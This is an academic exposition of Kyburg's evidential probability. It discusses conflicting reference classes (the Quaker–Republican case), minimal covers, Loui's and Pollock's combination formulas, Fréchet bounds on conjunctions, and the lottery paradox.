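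It follows from these numbers that Alfred paid. Only ten guests paid, but nine paying Scouts and two paying Canadians would make eleven unless someone is in both groups, and only Alfred is. If the agent noticed this, Kyburg's rules would give the right answer, because she would then know the frequency in the class that contains only Alfred. This is a good example of what Loui meant by a lack of locality. If 20 people had paid, the argument would fail and the puzzle would remain.

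Suppose a hospital has two statistical models that predict each patient's chance of readmission. Both are correct on average for every class of patients checked so far, yet they often disagree about individuals. Roth and Tolbert's method uses these disagreements to define new reference classes. One class contains the patients to whom model A gives a clearly higher probability than model B does, and the other contains those to whom it gives a clearly lower one. If the models disagree often, at least one of these classes is large enough to study. Suppose that in the first class A predicts 50% on average and B predicts 30%. The actual readmission rate can't be close to both. If it is 45%, B's predictions for this class are too low on average, and the hospital can correct them.

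Each correction reduces the model's average squared error by at least a fixed amount. The error can't fall below zero, so the process has to end, and it ends only when the models rarely disagree by much. Roth and Tolbert estimate that two reasonably accurate models need about 800 rounds and fewer than 34,000 patient records to agree to within five percentage points on 95% of patients.

The method works by adding data, so in Kyburg's terms it changes the body of knowledge, whereas his rules are for an agent who has to judge a statement on what she knows now. The method guarantees agreement only for most patients, and the models may differ widely on the other 5%. Roth and Tolbert accept that it can't settle a single case. The disagreement about Alfred concerns one man at one rodeo, and there is no large group of similar cases for checking whether the figure for Scouts or for Canadians is closer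 to the truth.

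## When two reference classes conflict and neither is more specific

Alfred, who is at the rodeo, is both a former Boy Scout and a Canadian, and neither group is part of the other. An agent judging whether he paid has two conflicting reference classes and one target property, paying. She needs to know how often that property occurs among individuals who belong to both classes. In the urn example, which involved a conjunction, she had one reference class, the balls, and needed to know how often two target properties, red and light, occurred together in it.

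Known frequencies of two properties limit how often they occur together. If 70 of 100 balls are red and 60 are light, at least 30 must be both. But when an individual belongs to two reference classes, the frequencies of a property in each class often place no limit on its frequency among members of both.

Kyburg's example in *Epistemological Relevance and Statistical Knowledge* is person 18, who is a Quaker and a Republican. In the example, 90% of Quakers are pacifists, but only 20% of Republicans are. Neither class is more specific than the other, so the agent can't use specificity to choose between the two figures, and the agent has no figure for Republican Quakers. Logicians call this sort of case the Nixon Diamond, after Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican.

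### Why the two frequencies leave the overlap open

Suppose there are 1,000 Quakers and 1,000 Republicans, and 50 people are both. Of the Quakers, 900 are pacifists, and of the Republicans, 200 are, so all 50 could be pacifists. But 100 Quakers and 800 Republicans are not pacifists, so none of the 50 might be. The frequency of pacifists among Republican Quakers can be anything from 0 to 1.

This changes if the overlap is large. If 150 people are both Quakers and Republicans, at least 50 of them must be pacifists, because only 100 Quakers are non-pacifists. If 300 people are both, again at most 100 of them can be non-pacifists, and at most 200 can be pacifists, because only 200 Republicans are. So exactly 200 are pacifists, and the frequency is 2/3. Loui pointed out that an agent who knows how far each class overlaps the other can, with some effort, compute such bounds, but Kyburg's agent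 doesn't know the overlap.

### From ignorance to the shortest cover

Reichenbach thought logic could not resolve such a conflict. In *Uncertain Inference* (2001), Kyburg and Teng quote his remark that the probabilities in two classes don't determine the probability in their intersection. They add that the best a logician can do is recommend gathering more data.

Kyburg's early rules left the agent in much the same position. The figures for Quakers and Republicans conflict, and neither displaces the other, so she can't use either. That leaves only the class of Republican Quakers, for which the interval is [0, 1]. In 1988 Kyburg found it "not entirely unreasonable" that conflicting information should leave us ignorant. He thought we could sometimes do better, but he doubted that any completely general procedure was credible.

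Kyburg for a time endorsed a method of Loui's that uses pairs of individuals. According to Murtezaoğlu, he changed his mind in *Evidential Probability*, where he argued for using a *cover*, the shortest interval that contains all the intervals in a group. The intervals for Quakers and Republicans are [0.9, 0.9] and [0.2, 0.2], so the probability that person 18 is a pacifist is their cover, [0.2, 0.9].

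If there are more than two statistics, the agent has to know which ones to cover. Haenni and colleagues define a *difference set* as a non-empty group of the available intervals that includes every interval that conflicts with any member of the group. The agent finds the cover of every difference set and uses the shortest, called the *minimal cover*. This is how the strength rule deals with conflicts that richness and specificity haven't resolved.

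For example, suppose the agent also knows that between 10% and 95% of the people in person 18's town are pacifists. The town's interval, [0.1, 0.95], contains both of the other figures and so conflicts with neither. There are three difference sets:

| Difference set | Cover |
|---|---|
| Quakers, Republicans | [0.2, 0.9] |
| Town | [0.1, 0.95] |
| Quakers, Republicans, town | [0.1, 0.95] |

The Quakers alone are not a difference set, because a difference set that includes them must also include the Republicans, whose figure conflicts with theirs. The shortest cover of any difference set is [0.2, 0.9], so the vague figure for the town does not affect the result.

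Now suppose she learns that at least 30% of the town are pacifists. The town's interval becomes [0.3, 0.95], which conflicts with the Republicans' 0.2. Any difference set that includes one of the three intervals now has to include all of them, so the more precise figure for the town widens her interval for person 18 to [0.2, 0.95].

It is also unclear what justifies a cover. *Two Problems of Direct Inference* points out that if the frequencies in two classes are 0.4 and 0.6, concluding [0.4, 0.6] appears reasonable, and many people will share that intuition. But the cover doesn't limit the frequency among Republican Quakers, whereas the earlier interval did limit the frequency among zinc balls. Someone who pays 95 cents per Republican Quaker for tickets that each pay a dollar if that person is a pacifist will make money if they all are, so this case lacks the certain loss that supported Kyburg's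 limits.

### The berries

Murtezaoğlu and Kyburg thought that the minimal cover was often wider than it needed to be. In their example, a hungry agent has found some soft, red berries in a certain region on a rainy day. She knows how often berries in four classes have been good to eat:

- red berries: [0.70, 0.90]
- berries picked on rainy days: [0.30, 0.50]
- berries from this region: [0.70, 0.75]
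- soft berries: [0.35, 0.45]

She doesn't know that any of these classes is part of another. The figures for red berries and for the region both conflict with the figures for soft berries and for rainy days. The only difference set contains all four, and its cover is [0.30, 0.90].

Murtezaoğlu and Kyburg's modified procedure starts with the narrowest interval and sets aside every interval that contains it. It repeats this with the narrowest remaining interval until none are left, then takes the cover of the chosen intervals. Here the first choice is the region's interval, [0.70, 0.75], which eliminates the interval for red berries. The second is the interval for soft berries, [0.35, 0.45], which eliminates the one for rainy days. The cover of the two chosen intervals is [0.35, 0.75].

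The improvement can be much larger. With the intervals [0.3, 0.4], [0, 0.5], [0.4, 0.7] and [0.4, 1], the original rule gives [0, 1], while the modified procedure gives [0.3, 0.7]. The modified procedure also removes the oddity about person 18's town. The town's interval of [0.3, 0.95] contains the Quakers' figure, so the procedure drops it and the answer stays at [0.2, 0.9]. If none of the intervals contains another, the two methods agree.

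Murtezaoğlu and Kyburg argued for the change on the grounds that weak evidence shouldn't undermine stronger evidence that it is consistent with. They imagined several independent agents. One knows only the figures for red berries and for the region, and settles on [0.70, 0.75]. Another knows only the figures for soft berries and for rainy days, and settles on [0.35, 0.45]. The cover includes both opinions. Murtezaoğlu and Kyburg admitted that these agents would not hold those opinions if each knew what the others knew.

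That is a serious admission, since the hungry agent knows all four figures. The interval for the region may be narrow only because somebody sampled more berries there, which is no reason to think the region matters more than the color. The later rules, as Haenni and colleagues state them, still use difference sets, so they give the berries [0.30, 0.90].

### A change in the third decimal

Kyburg acknowledged that his rules are very sensitive to small changes in what the agent knows. Suppose ball 14 is zinc and heavy. The proportion of red balls is between 0.499 and 0.502 among the zinc balls and between 0.499 and 0.501 among the heavy ones. The agent has no record of the color of any ball that is both zinc and heavy. The interval for heavy balls lies inside the interval for zinc balls, so the probability that ball 14 is red is [0.499, 0.501].

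Now suppose she knows only that the proportion among heavy balls is between 0.498 and 0.501. The two intervals conflict. Under Kyburg's 1988 rules, she falls back on the class of heavy zinc balls, and the probability becomes [0, 1]. The most she can reasonably pay for a one-dollar ticket on red rises from 50.1 cents to a dollar.

One of Kyburg's two replies was to round the figures. To two decimal places, both classes have a proportion of 0.50, and the conflict disappears. The program that he and Murtezaoğlu wrote has a setting for how many decimal places count when it tests for conflict. But a small change can still create a conflict after rounding, because an endpoint that shifts from 0.5049 to 0.5051 rounds to 0.51 instead of 0.50. Kyburg hoped to find a principled way to choose the level of rounding, but admitted that he didn't yet have one.

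His other reply was that the jump is "not such a bad thing to be stuck with". If we really need three decimal places, he argued, we should respond to the conflict between the two classes by looking for more direct evidence about heavy zinc balls.

The advice is good, but it was just as good before the change. In both cases, the agent knows nothing about heavy zinc balls in particular, and about half of the zinc balls and about half of the heavy balls are red. If her ignorance of the overlap justifies [0, 1] after the change, it's hard to see why it didn't before.

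Covers offer a better repair than either reply. The cover of [0.499, 0.502] and [0.498, 0.501] is [0.498, 0.502], so a small change in the evidence now produces a small change in the answer. But covers don't remove every jump. Suppose the interval is [0.50, 0.52] for zinc balls and [0.10, 0.52] for heavy ones. The first interval lies inside the second, so the answer is [0.50, 0.52]. If the agent then learns that at most 51% of the heavy balls are red, the second interval becomes [0.10, 0.51]. The two intervals now conflict, and their cover is [0.10, 0.52]. The modified procedure gives the same result.

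### Loui's pairs

Other philosophers wanted a single number. In a method of Loui's that Kyburg later gave up, we take pairs made up of one Quaker and one Republican, and keep only those in which both people are pacifists or neither is. Person 18 paired with himself is such a pair, since he is both a Quaker and a Republican and the two members are the same person. He is a pacifist if and only if both members of that pair are. So the proportion of the kept pairs in which both people are pacifists is a candidate for the probability that he is a pacifist.

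With ten Quakers and ten Republicans, there are 100 pairs. Nine Quakers and two Republicans are pacifists, which makes 18 pairs of pacifists. One Quaker and eight Republicans are not, which makes eight pairs of non-pacifists. The other 74 pairs are mixed, and Loui's class leaves them out. The frequency of pacifist pairs among the remaining 26 is 18/26, or about 0.69. In general, if the frequencies in the two classes are x and y, the formula is

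g(x, y) = xy / (1 − x − y + 2xy).

The calculation is easier to understand in terms of odds. A frequency of 0.9 is odds of 9 to 1, and a frequency of 0.2 is odds of 1 to 4. Multiplying them gives 9 to 4, which is a probability of 9/13, or 0.69 again. If one of the classes has a frequency of 0.5, its odds are 1 to 1, so it has no effect on the result. If both frequencies are above 0.5, the result is higher than either.

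Loui acknowledged that using this class is like assuming a kind of independence. The pairs match every Quaker with every Republican, so they contain no information about how the two memberships interact in one person. Quakers who join the Republican Party might do so partly because they aren't pacifists, and then 0.69 would be too high. But under Loui's rules, if the agent has a figure for Republican Quakers that conflicts with 0.69, she has to use that figure.

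Murtezaoğlu and Kyburg (1990), in *An Evidential Probability Shell User's Manual for version 1.00*, explained that they had lost confidence in the method as a general one while writing and testing their program, mainly because they had found "clear-cut" counterexamples. Their program lets users compare several methods on the same question. In one sample run, an object belongs to four sets, with these frequencies for the target property:

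- set 1: [0.1, 0.2]
- set 2: [0.5, 0.54]
- set 3: [0.1, 0.53]
- set 4: [0.1, 0.6]

Set 2 is part of set 1, so its figure should displace the figure for set 1. The version of the program that uses covers gives [0.10, 0.54]. A version that discards set 1 and then applies g gives [0.10, 0.57]. But a version that forms the combinations before it discards anything gives about [0.01, 0.67], because combinations that include set 1 still affect the result. The lower end is far below any of the original figures because g combines two frequencies of 0.1 into 0.012, as if they were separate pieces of evidence against the property. The number of combinations also grows quickly, and ten classes yield more than a thousand.

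### Pollock and the base rate

Pollock, in *Probable Probabilities*, complained that Kyburg's intervals ignore how evidence can add up. In his example, Bernard has symptoms that give him a 0.6 probability of having a rare disease. He then tests positive on two seemingly unrelated tests. Among people with his symptoms, 70% of those who test positive on the first test have the disease, as do 75% of those who test positive on the second. Pollock took Kyburg's answer to be [0.7, 0.75]. But two positive results should make the disease more likely than either does alone.

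Pollock's formula uses the frequencies r and s in the two classes and also a, the frequency of the property in a wider population that includes both:

Y(r, s : a) = rs(1 − a) / (a(1 − r − s) + rs).

For Bernard, Y(0.7, 0.75 : 0.6) is 0.21/0.255, or about 0.82. (Pollock printed 0.875, which is the value for a = 0.5.)

When a is 0.5, the numerator becomes 0.5rs and the denominator becomes 0.5(1 − r − s) + rs. Doubling both gives rs / (1 − r − s + 2rs), which is Loui's g. Pollock multiplies the odds for the two classes, as Loui does, and then divides by the odds for the wider population. If half the population has the property, those odds are 1, so the division changes nothing. Pollock noted that the result for a = 0.5 is also equivalent to Dempster's rule, a method of combining evidence.

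The base rate can change Y considerably. If 20% of the whole population are pacifists, Republicans are as likely as average to be pacifists, so Y gives person 18 the Quakers' figure of 0.9. If only 10% of the population are pacifists, Republicans are more likely than average to be pacifists, and Y rises to about 0.95. If 90% are, Quakers are average, and Y falls to the Republicans' figure of 0.2.

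Pollock used a rare disease to show what goes wrong without the base rate. Suppose 10% of people have the disease and, for each of two tests, 40% of those who test positive have it, four times the base rate. For someone who tests positive on both, Y gives a probability of 0.8. But g, which leaves out the base rate, gives about 0.31, so a second positive test would make the disease less likely. Kyburg's rules give 0.4, because the two figures are identical and so don't conflict.

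| Frequencies in the two classes | Shortest cover | g | Y with a base rate of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.2 | [0.2, 0.9] | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| 0.4 and 0.6 | [0.4, 0.6] | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 0.6 and 0.7 | [0.6, 0.7] | 0.78 | 0.97 |
| 0.4 and 0.4 | [0.4, 0.4] | 0.31 | 0.80 |

Y is the right answer if membership in one class is independent of membership in the other, both among those who have the property and among those who don't. For the tests, this means that a positive result on one doesn't change the probability of a positive result on the other, both among people with the disease and among people without it. If the tests detect the same chemical and always agree, the second adds no information, and the probability is 0.4.

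Pollock didn't simply assume this independence. He argued for it by counting. If someone picks a subset of ten million objects, it could have any size, but about 99% of all the subsets have a size within 0.08% of five million. Similarly, among all the ways of choosing two classes and a property with the frequencies r, s and a, nearly all give a frequency close to Y in the overlap, provided that the population is large. Pollock concluded that it is reasonable to expect Y until we learn otherwise. (He defended treating properties as independent by default in the same way.)

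The mathematics is correct, but it gives every possible class equal weight. Doctors don't choose tests by picking random sets of patients, and people don't become Quakers or Republicans at random. So we can infer little about the few classes that people have reason to name from how nearly all classes behave.

### Thorn's more specific class

Thorn, in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem*, arrived at the same class of pairs and the same formula as Loui. In Thorn's example, Robert lives in a south-facing apartment on the third floor. Car owners make up 60% of the residents of south-facing apartments and 40% of third-floor residents. The formula gives a probability of 0.5 that Robert owns a car, which seems fair because the evidence for and against is evenly balanced.

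Thorn argued that anyone who prefers more specific classes has to accept this result. Each pair in the class consists of a Quaker and a Republican, in that order, who agree about pacifism, so the class is more specific than the Quakers or the Republicans alone. Its frequency can always be calculated from the two known frequencies. Thorn thought that Kyburg and Teng's richness rule committed them to using that frequency instead of a cover.

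Thorn also criticized Pollock's use of the base rate. If half the members of each class have a property but only 1% of the wider population do, Y gives a probability of 0.99 that a member of both classes has it. Thorn took the wider population to be the set of all objects, of which gun owners, for example, make up a tiny part. Pollock could reply that people with Bernard's symptoms are a more sensible population for Bernard's disease, but then the agent has to choose a population and faces the reference class problem again.

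Unlike Pollock, Thorn didn't claim that the frequency in the overlap is probably close to the calculated number. It could be anything, and in Thorn's view not knowing it is no worse than not knowing the frequency in the class that contains only Robert. Thorn's claim is more modest, but an agent who follows Thorn will still accept the same bets on every Republican Quaker as someone who thinks 69% of them are pacifists.

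A referee raised a harder problem. Instead of pairs, we can use triples of one Quaker and two Republicans who all agree about pacifism. These triples are more specific than the pairs, but they count the evidence about Republicans twice. For person 18 they give 0.9 × 0.2² / (0.9 × 0.2² + 0.1 × 0.8²) = 0.36. Triples of two Quakers and one Republican give about 0.95.

Thorn replied that we can always find a more specific class that restores the original answer, such as the triples in which the two Republicans are the same person. But then a class of quadruples can overturn that one, and so on without end. Thorn's solution was to limit how many members a group may have, since any such limit preserves the original answer. Thorn conceded that there is no direct and compelling argument for a limit, but argued indirectly that without one, even the simplest direct inference would fail. If 60% of a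 class have some property, then the pairs from that class whose members both have the property or both lack it form a more specific class, in which the frequency is 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16) = 9/13, or about 69%.

This example seems to be a stronger argument against using the pairs than for a limit on size. Nobody should move from 60% to 69% without learning anything. The increase comes entirely from selecting pairs whose members agree about the target property, which is also how Loui and Thorn get 0.69 for person 18. Thorn assumed that direct inferences from gerrymandered classes don't count, but offered no test in that article for recognizing such classes. A test that excluded every class defined by agreement about the target property would stop the regress without any limit on size, but it would also exclude Thorn's solution.

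## Why two point probabilities leave a range for the conjunction

The agent at the urn, who has one reference class and two target properties, is in a better position. She knows that 70 of the 100 balls are red and 60 are light, which limits how many can be both.

### Four kinds of ball

Every ball is either red or not, and either light or not, so there are four kinds of ball. Let t be the proportion that are both red and light. The other three proportions follow from t and the two counts:

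| | Light | Not light | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | t | 0.7 − t | 0.7 |
| Not red | 0.6 − t | t − 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Total | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 |

The last cell is what remains when we subtract the other three from 1.

None of these proportions can be negative. Since 0.6 − t is at least 0, t is at most 0.6, and since t − 0.3 is at least 0, t is at least 0.3. The other two cells only require t to be between 0 and 0.7, which already follows from these bounds. So between 30% and 60% of the balls are both red and light.

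Both ends of the range are possible. Suppose there are ten balls, numbered 1 to 10, and balls 1 to 7 are red. If balls 1 to 6 are the light ones, six balls are both red and light. If balls 5 to 10 are the light ones, only balls 5, 6 and 7 are both. Each case has seven red balls and six light ones, so the two counts don't determine how many balls are both. In the urn of 100, the number of red, light balls could be any whole number from 30 to 60.

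Pollock used the probabilities 0.7 and 0.6 to show how little follows from the probability calculus alone. The probability of the conjunction can be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.6, and that of the disjunction ("red or light, or both") anywhere from 0.7 to 1. He called this limitation the problem of sparse probability knowledge.

### The bounds for any two frequencies

If the two marginal frequencies are p and q, the four cells are t, p − t, q − t and 1 − p − q + t. None of them is negative exactly when

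max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ t ≤ min(p, q).

These bounds can't be any tighter, because the overlap between the two groups can equal either one. Suppose the whole population stands in a line, with everything that has the first property at the left end. If everything that has the second property is also at the left end, the smaller group lies entirely inside the larger one, and the overlap is min(p, q). If the second group is at the right end, the groups overlap only when p + q is greater than 1, and the overlap is then p + q − 1. Otherwise it is 0.

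George Boole worked out limits of this kind in *The Laws of Thought* (1854), and Maurice Fréchet returned to them in 1935. Writers now usually call them the Fréchet or Boole–Fréchet bounds.

The width of the range is the smallest of p, q, 1 − p and 1 − q. For the urn, the width is 0.3. The range is widest when both frequencies are 0.5, since the joint frequency can then be anything from 0 to 0.5. It shrinks to a point only if one of the properties belongs to all members of the class or to none. Two frequencies of 0.99 leave a narrow range, from 0.98 to 0.99.

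Many-valued logic uses the same two formulas as rival definitions of "and", called the Łukasiewicz t-norm and the minimum t-norm. A logician who adopts one of them gets a single value for every conjunction, but the agent at the urn has no reason to adopt either, because her counts are compatible with both. Gilio and Sanfilippo (2013), in *Quasi Conjunction, Quasi Disjunction, T-norms and T-conorms*, found that functions of this family also give the bounds when the joined statements are conditionals, such as "if the ball is zinc, it is red".

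### From the urn to ball 17

The arithmetic so far concerns the whole urn, but she wants a probability for ball 17. She knows that ball 17 is in the urn, and she can deduce from her counts that between 30% and 60% of the balls are both red and light. If the urn is the right reference class, Kyburg's definition gives "ball 17 is red and ball 17 is light" the probability [0.3, 0.6].

None of the other available statistics is stronger, such as that between 10% and 90% of the balls are both, or that the class containing only ball 17 has the interval [0, 1]. Neither interval conflicts with [0.3, 0.6], so the strength rule selects [0.3, 0.6] as the narrowest. She can't narrow it further, because for every number from 30 to 60, an urn with that many balls that are both would fit everything she knows. Kyburg made the same point in *Semantics for Interval Probabilities*, using models, which are complete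 ways things could be, instead of urns.

The argument from certain loss supports these limits too. Suppose there is a ticket for each of the 100 balls that pays a dollar if the ball is both red and light. If she buys all the tickets at 65 cents each, she spends $65 and gets back at most $60. If she sells them all at 25 cents each, she collects $25 and pays out at least $30. At 45 cents each, she might gain or lose either way.

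The agent must combine the two frequencies before making a single direct inference from the result. Kyburg's *In Defence of Intervals* states that the probability calculus applies directly to the known frequencies but only constrains the intervals for individual statements. This procedure requires that both frequencies come from the same class and that no other class displace the urn as the reference class. If the class of pairs that Kyburg used in that paper displaced it, the probability would be 0.42.

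### What Kyburg proved about conjunctions

In *Representing Knowledge and Evidence for Decision*, Kyburg (1986) listed several properties of his intervals, citing his 1961 and 1974 books, among other works, for the proofs. The list has a formula for negation but none for conjunction. A longer list in *Rational Belief* (Kyburg 1983) also lacks a formula for conjunction, but two of the properties on it restrict what the probability of a conjunction can be.

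If one statement entails another, the lower end of the first statement's interval can't be above the lower end of the second's. Since "red and light" entails both "red" and "light", its lower end is at most 0.6. The formula for negation extends this rule to the upper ends. "Not light" entails "not both red and light", so the lower end for "not both" is at least 0.4, and the upper end for "both" is at most 0.6.

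The other property is that, for any finite set of statements, there is a single-valued probability function that obeys the usual axioms and gives each statement a value inside its interval. For the statements "ball 17 is red", "ball 17 is light" and "ball 17 is red and light", the function has to give the first two exactly 0.7 and 0.6, so it gives the conjunction a value between 0.3 and 0.6. That value also has to lie inside the conjunction's own interval, so the interval must share at least one point with [0.3, 0.6].

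Kyburg's general theorems don't imply the answer [0.3, 0.6], which depends on choosing the urn as the reference class. The intervals [0.42, 0.42] and [0, 0.5] would also satisfy both properties.

The chapter *Evidential Probability* in Kyburg and Teng's 2001 book begins with two demands: probabilities should reflect frequencies in the world, and everything we know about an event should determine its probability. The first is a reason not to choose a number from the range without a known frequency behind it. The second is a reason not to fall back on [0, 1], since that would ignore two good counts.

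### Approximate frequencies

Suppose she knows only that between 65% and 75% of the balls are red and that between 55% and 65% are light. The joint frequency is lowest if both proportions are as low as possible and the groups overlap as little as they can, which gives 0.65 + 0.55 − 1 = 0.2. It is highest if both proportions are as high as possible and the smaller group lies inside the larger, which gives 0.65. In general, if the two intervals are [p₁, p₂] and [q₁, q₂], the conjunction has the interval

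[max(0, p₁ + q₁ − 1), min(p₂, q₂)].

This formula assumes that any value in the first interval can occur with any value in the second. If the agent knows of a connection between them, the interval it gives can be far too wide. An example adapted from *Semantics for Interval Probabilities* shows this. A die lands on each of the numbers one to four in 10% of rolls, and five and six share the remaining 60% in an unknown proportion. "The die does not land on five" then has the probability [0.4, 1], and so does "the die does not land on six". The formula gives their conjunction [0, 1]. But both statements are true exactly when the die lands on one, two, three or four. This happens in 40% of rolls, so the conjunction has a point probability of 0.4 even though neither conjunct has a point probability.

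### More than two conjuncts

With more than two properties, counting exceptions is easier. Suppose 90% of the balls in the urn are also smooth. Then 30% are not red, 40% are not light and 10% are not smooth. These groups may overlap, so together they contain at most 80% of the balls. The remaining balls, at least 20%, are red, light and smooth.

For n properties with frequencies p₁ to pₙ, the joint frequency is at most the smallest of them. It is at least

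1 − [(1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂) + … + (1 − pₙ)],

or 0 if that number is negative. The joint frequency reaches this minimum when no ball is an exception in more than one way. If there are more exceptions than balls, they can cover the whole urn, and then no ball has every property.

The minimum falls quickly as properties are added. If each property belongs to 90% of the balls, at least 80% of the balls must have both of two properties and at least 50% must have all of five, but there may be none that have all of ten. The maximum remains 90% throughout. A rule that requires ten such conditions to hold together may therefore be of little use, since they might almost never do so. *Degradation in Probability Logic*, a study of how inferences behave as premises accumulate, attributes a more general problem to this decline. With enough premises, several common forms of inference yield only the interval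 [0, 1].

Even knowing how often each pair of properties occurs together doesn't always determine how often all three do. Suppose one set of four balls has one that is red only, one light only, one smooth only, and one all three. Each property belongs to two balls, and each pair of properties occurs together in one ball. Suppose a second set has one ball that is red and light, one red and smooth, one light and smooth, and one with none of these properties. The single and paired frequencies are the same as in the first set, but no ball has all three properties.

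### What would close the gap

For two properties, one more number is enough. If someone counts the balls that are neither red nor light and finds 15, then t − 0.3 = 0.15, so t is 0.45. Counting any other cell of the table would do as well. Other facts about the urn can have the same effect:

| What the agent learns | Proportion both red and light |
|---|---|
| Every light ball is red | 0.6 |
| Every ball that isn't red is light | 0.3 |
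| Half of the red balls are light | 0.35 |
| Being red is independent of being light | 0.42 |
| Red balls are light at least as often as the others | between 0.42 and 0.6 |

The first two facts each empty one cell of the table, which puts t at one end of its range. Two properties can also be mutually exclusive, but red and light can't be in this urn because their frequencies add up to more than 1. If 70% of the balls were entirely red and 20% entirely blue, the probability that ball 17 is both would be 0.

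"Half of the red balls are light" is a conditional frequency, the degree of coupling that Reichenbach thought the calculation needed. Her two counts already limit the proportion of red balls that are light, which is t divided by 0.7, to between 3/7 and 6/7. If she learns that this proportion is between 0.5 and 0.6, the joint frequency t is between 0.35 and 0.42.

Independence is also a fact about the urn. It means that light balls are as common among the red balls as in the whole urn. An agent can know of no connection between color and weight without knowing that there is none, so assuming independence by default needs a separate defense.

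### Why a complete count leaves the range in place

The agent in this case has counted every red ball and every light ball, so the range does not come from sampling error. People often read an interval as a margin of error, and in many of Kyburg's examples the interval does come from sampling.

Suppose a warehouse holds millions of balls, of which 70% are red and 60% are light. One inspector checks the color of 100 balls, and another checks the weight of a different 100. If their samples match the true proportions, the usual 95% margins of error are about nine points for red and ten for light, and the interval for "red and light" is about [0.11, 0.70]. With 10,000 balls each, it is about [0.28, 0.61]. If each inspector checks every ball, it is [0.30, 0.60], and more separate checks of color and weight cannot narrow it.

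Suppose a third inspector takes just 100 balls but records both the color and the weight of each one, and 45 turn out to be both red and light. The margin of error is about ten points, so the interval is about [0.35, 0.55]. This small sample gives a narrower interval than two complete counts of the warehouse because it measures how often the two properties occur together.

### Accepting each of many statements

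The range is narrow for two nearly certain statements. If each has a frequency of 0.99, their conjunction lies between 0.98 and 0.99. The bounds become a problem when someone accepts many such statements into her body of knowledge.

In *The Logic of Risky Knowledge*, Kyburg defined a statement as acceptable if its lower probability is at least 1 − ε, where ε is the risk of error the agent tolerates. *Rational Belief* has an example with a tolerance of 0.01. An agent knows that a coin lands heads between 49% and 51% of the time and that the tosses are independent. The probability of seven heads in a row is at most 0.51⁷, or about 0.009, so she may accept that the next seven tosses will not all land heads.

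If each of n statements has a lower probability of 1 − ε, and the agent has a common reference class for them, the rule for exceptions guarantees only that their conjunction has a lower probability of at least 1 − nε. If ε is 0.01, the guaranteed lower probability for the conjunction of two statements is 0.98, which is too low for acceptance.

Kyburg proved that an agent can be entitled to accept two statements and not their conjunction. Suppose an urn holds 100 balls, exactly one of them black, and an agent draws a ball, puts it back and draws again. For each draw, the probability that the ball isn't black is 0.99, which is high enough for her to accept both statements. The probability that neither ball is black is 0.99², or 0.9801, which is too low for her to accept the conjunction.

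If the person instead keeps the first ball out of the urn, the black ball can't come up twice. The two possible errors then have no overlap, so the probability that neither ball is black is exactly 0.98, the guaranteed minimum.

An agent who wants to accept a conjunction can require a higher probability for each conjunct. To guarantee a probability of 0.99 for a conjunction of ten statements, she needs 0.999 for each. Logicians call the rule that lets one join accepted statements *adjunction*. In *When adjunction fails*, Teng (2012) looked for restricted versions of this rule by examining when the overall risk of error has a known limit.

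In *Representing Knowledge and Evidence for Decision*, Kyburg distinguished an *evidential corpus*, which holds the evidence, from a *practical corpus*, which holds the less secure statements that the agent accepts on that evidence and uses in making decisions. He wanted the conjunction of any two statements in the evidential corpus to qualify for the practical one. If the threshold for the practical corpus is p, he thought it plausible to set the threshold for evidence at √p. This is slightly too low, because multiplying the two probabilities to get p assumes that the statements are independent, an assumption that is easy to make without noticing. For p = 0.99, √p is about 0.99499, and without independence the guaranteed minimum for the conjunction is about 0.98997. Guaranteeing 0.99 without that assumption requires an evidential threshold of (1 + p)/2, which is 0.995.

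### The lottery

The best-known case of this kind is the *lottery paradox*, which Kyburg published in his 1961 book, *Probability and the Logic of Rational Belief*. A fair lottery has 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner. In Wheeler's (2007) version, from *A Review of the Lottery Paradox*, it is rational to accept a statement whose probability is greater than 0.99. The probability that ticket 1 will lose is 0.999, so it is rational to accept that it will lose. The same is true of every other ticket. If it is also rational to accept the conjunction of whatever one accepts, then it is rational to accept that every ticket will lose, even though one will win.

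Unlike the agent with the red and light balls, anyone who knows how this lottery works knows all the joint frequencies. A given group of k tickets will all lose if the winner is one of the other 1,000 − k, so the probability is exactly 1 − k/1,000. This is also the guaranteed minimum for k statements with a probability of 0.999 each. The conjunction reaches its minimum because two tickets can't both win, so each ticket added to the group brings a new way of being wrong. For comparison, the table also gives the probabilities for tickets in separate, independent lotteries with 1,000 tickets each:

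| Number of tickets that all lose | One lottery | Separate lotteries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| 10 | 0.990 | 0.99004 |
| 500 | 0.5 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.37 |

With a threshold of "greater than 0.99", an agent may accept that any nine tickets in the single lottery will all lose, since the probability is 0.991. She may not accept this of ten tickets, but only because the tenth brings the accumulated risk up to the limit she set.

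In *Lotteries, Knowledge, and Rational Belief*, Douven describes the paradox as a clash between three principles. The first, the "Lockean thesis", is that it is rational to believe a statement if and only if it is rational to have a degree of belief in it above some threshold close to 1. The second, the conjunction principle, is that if it is rational to believe each of two statements, it is rational to believe their conjunction. The third is that it is not rational to believe a contradiction. Many Bayesians avoid the clash by giving up the Lockean thesis, so nobody has to accept a statement just because it is very probable. Kyburg gave up the conjunction principle instead, and in 1970 he joked that those who insist on it everywhere suffer from "conjunctivitis".

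### Can a rational person accept statements that can't all be true?

The main objection is that Kyburg's agent holds inconsistent beliefs. She accepts of each ticket that it will lose, but also accepts that some ticket will win. In classical logic, every statement follows from inconsistent premises. Isaac Levi, whose theory of probability was otherwise close to Kyburg's, held that a person is committed to whatever follows from all the statements she accepts taken together, which would commit the agent to every statement.

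Kyburg agreed that accepting a statement commits a person to whatever follows from it alone. If a statement passes the probability threshold for acceptance, so does anything it entails, since the entailed statement is at least as probable. But a person may use several premises together only if their conjunction also passes. No accepted statement is a contradiction by itself, so no single one entails a contradiction.

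There is little room to accept closure under conjunction while rejecting full deductive closure. *The Logic of Risky Knowledge* includes a theorem that a set containing the consequences of each of its members is closed under conjunction if and only if it contains all the consequences of its members taken together. This is because whatever follows from several premises also follows from their conjunction, so an agent who may always form the conjunction may always draw the conclusion.

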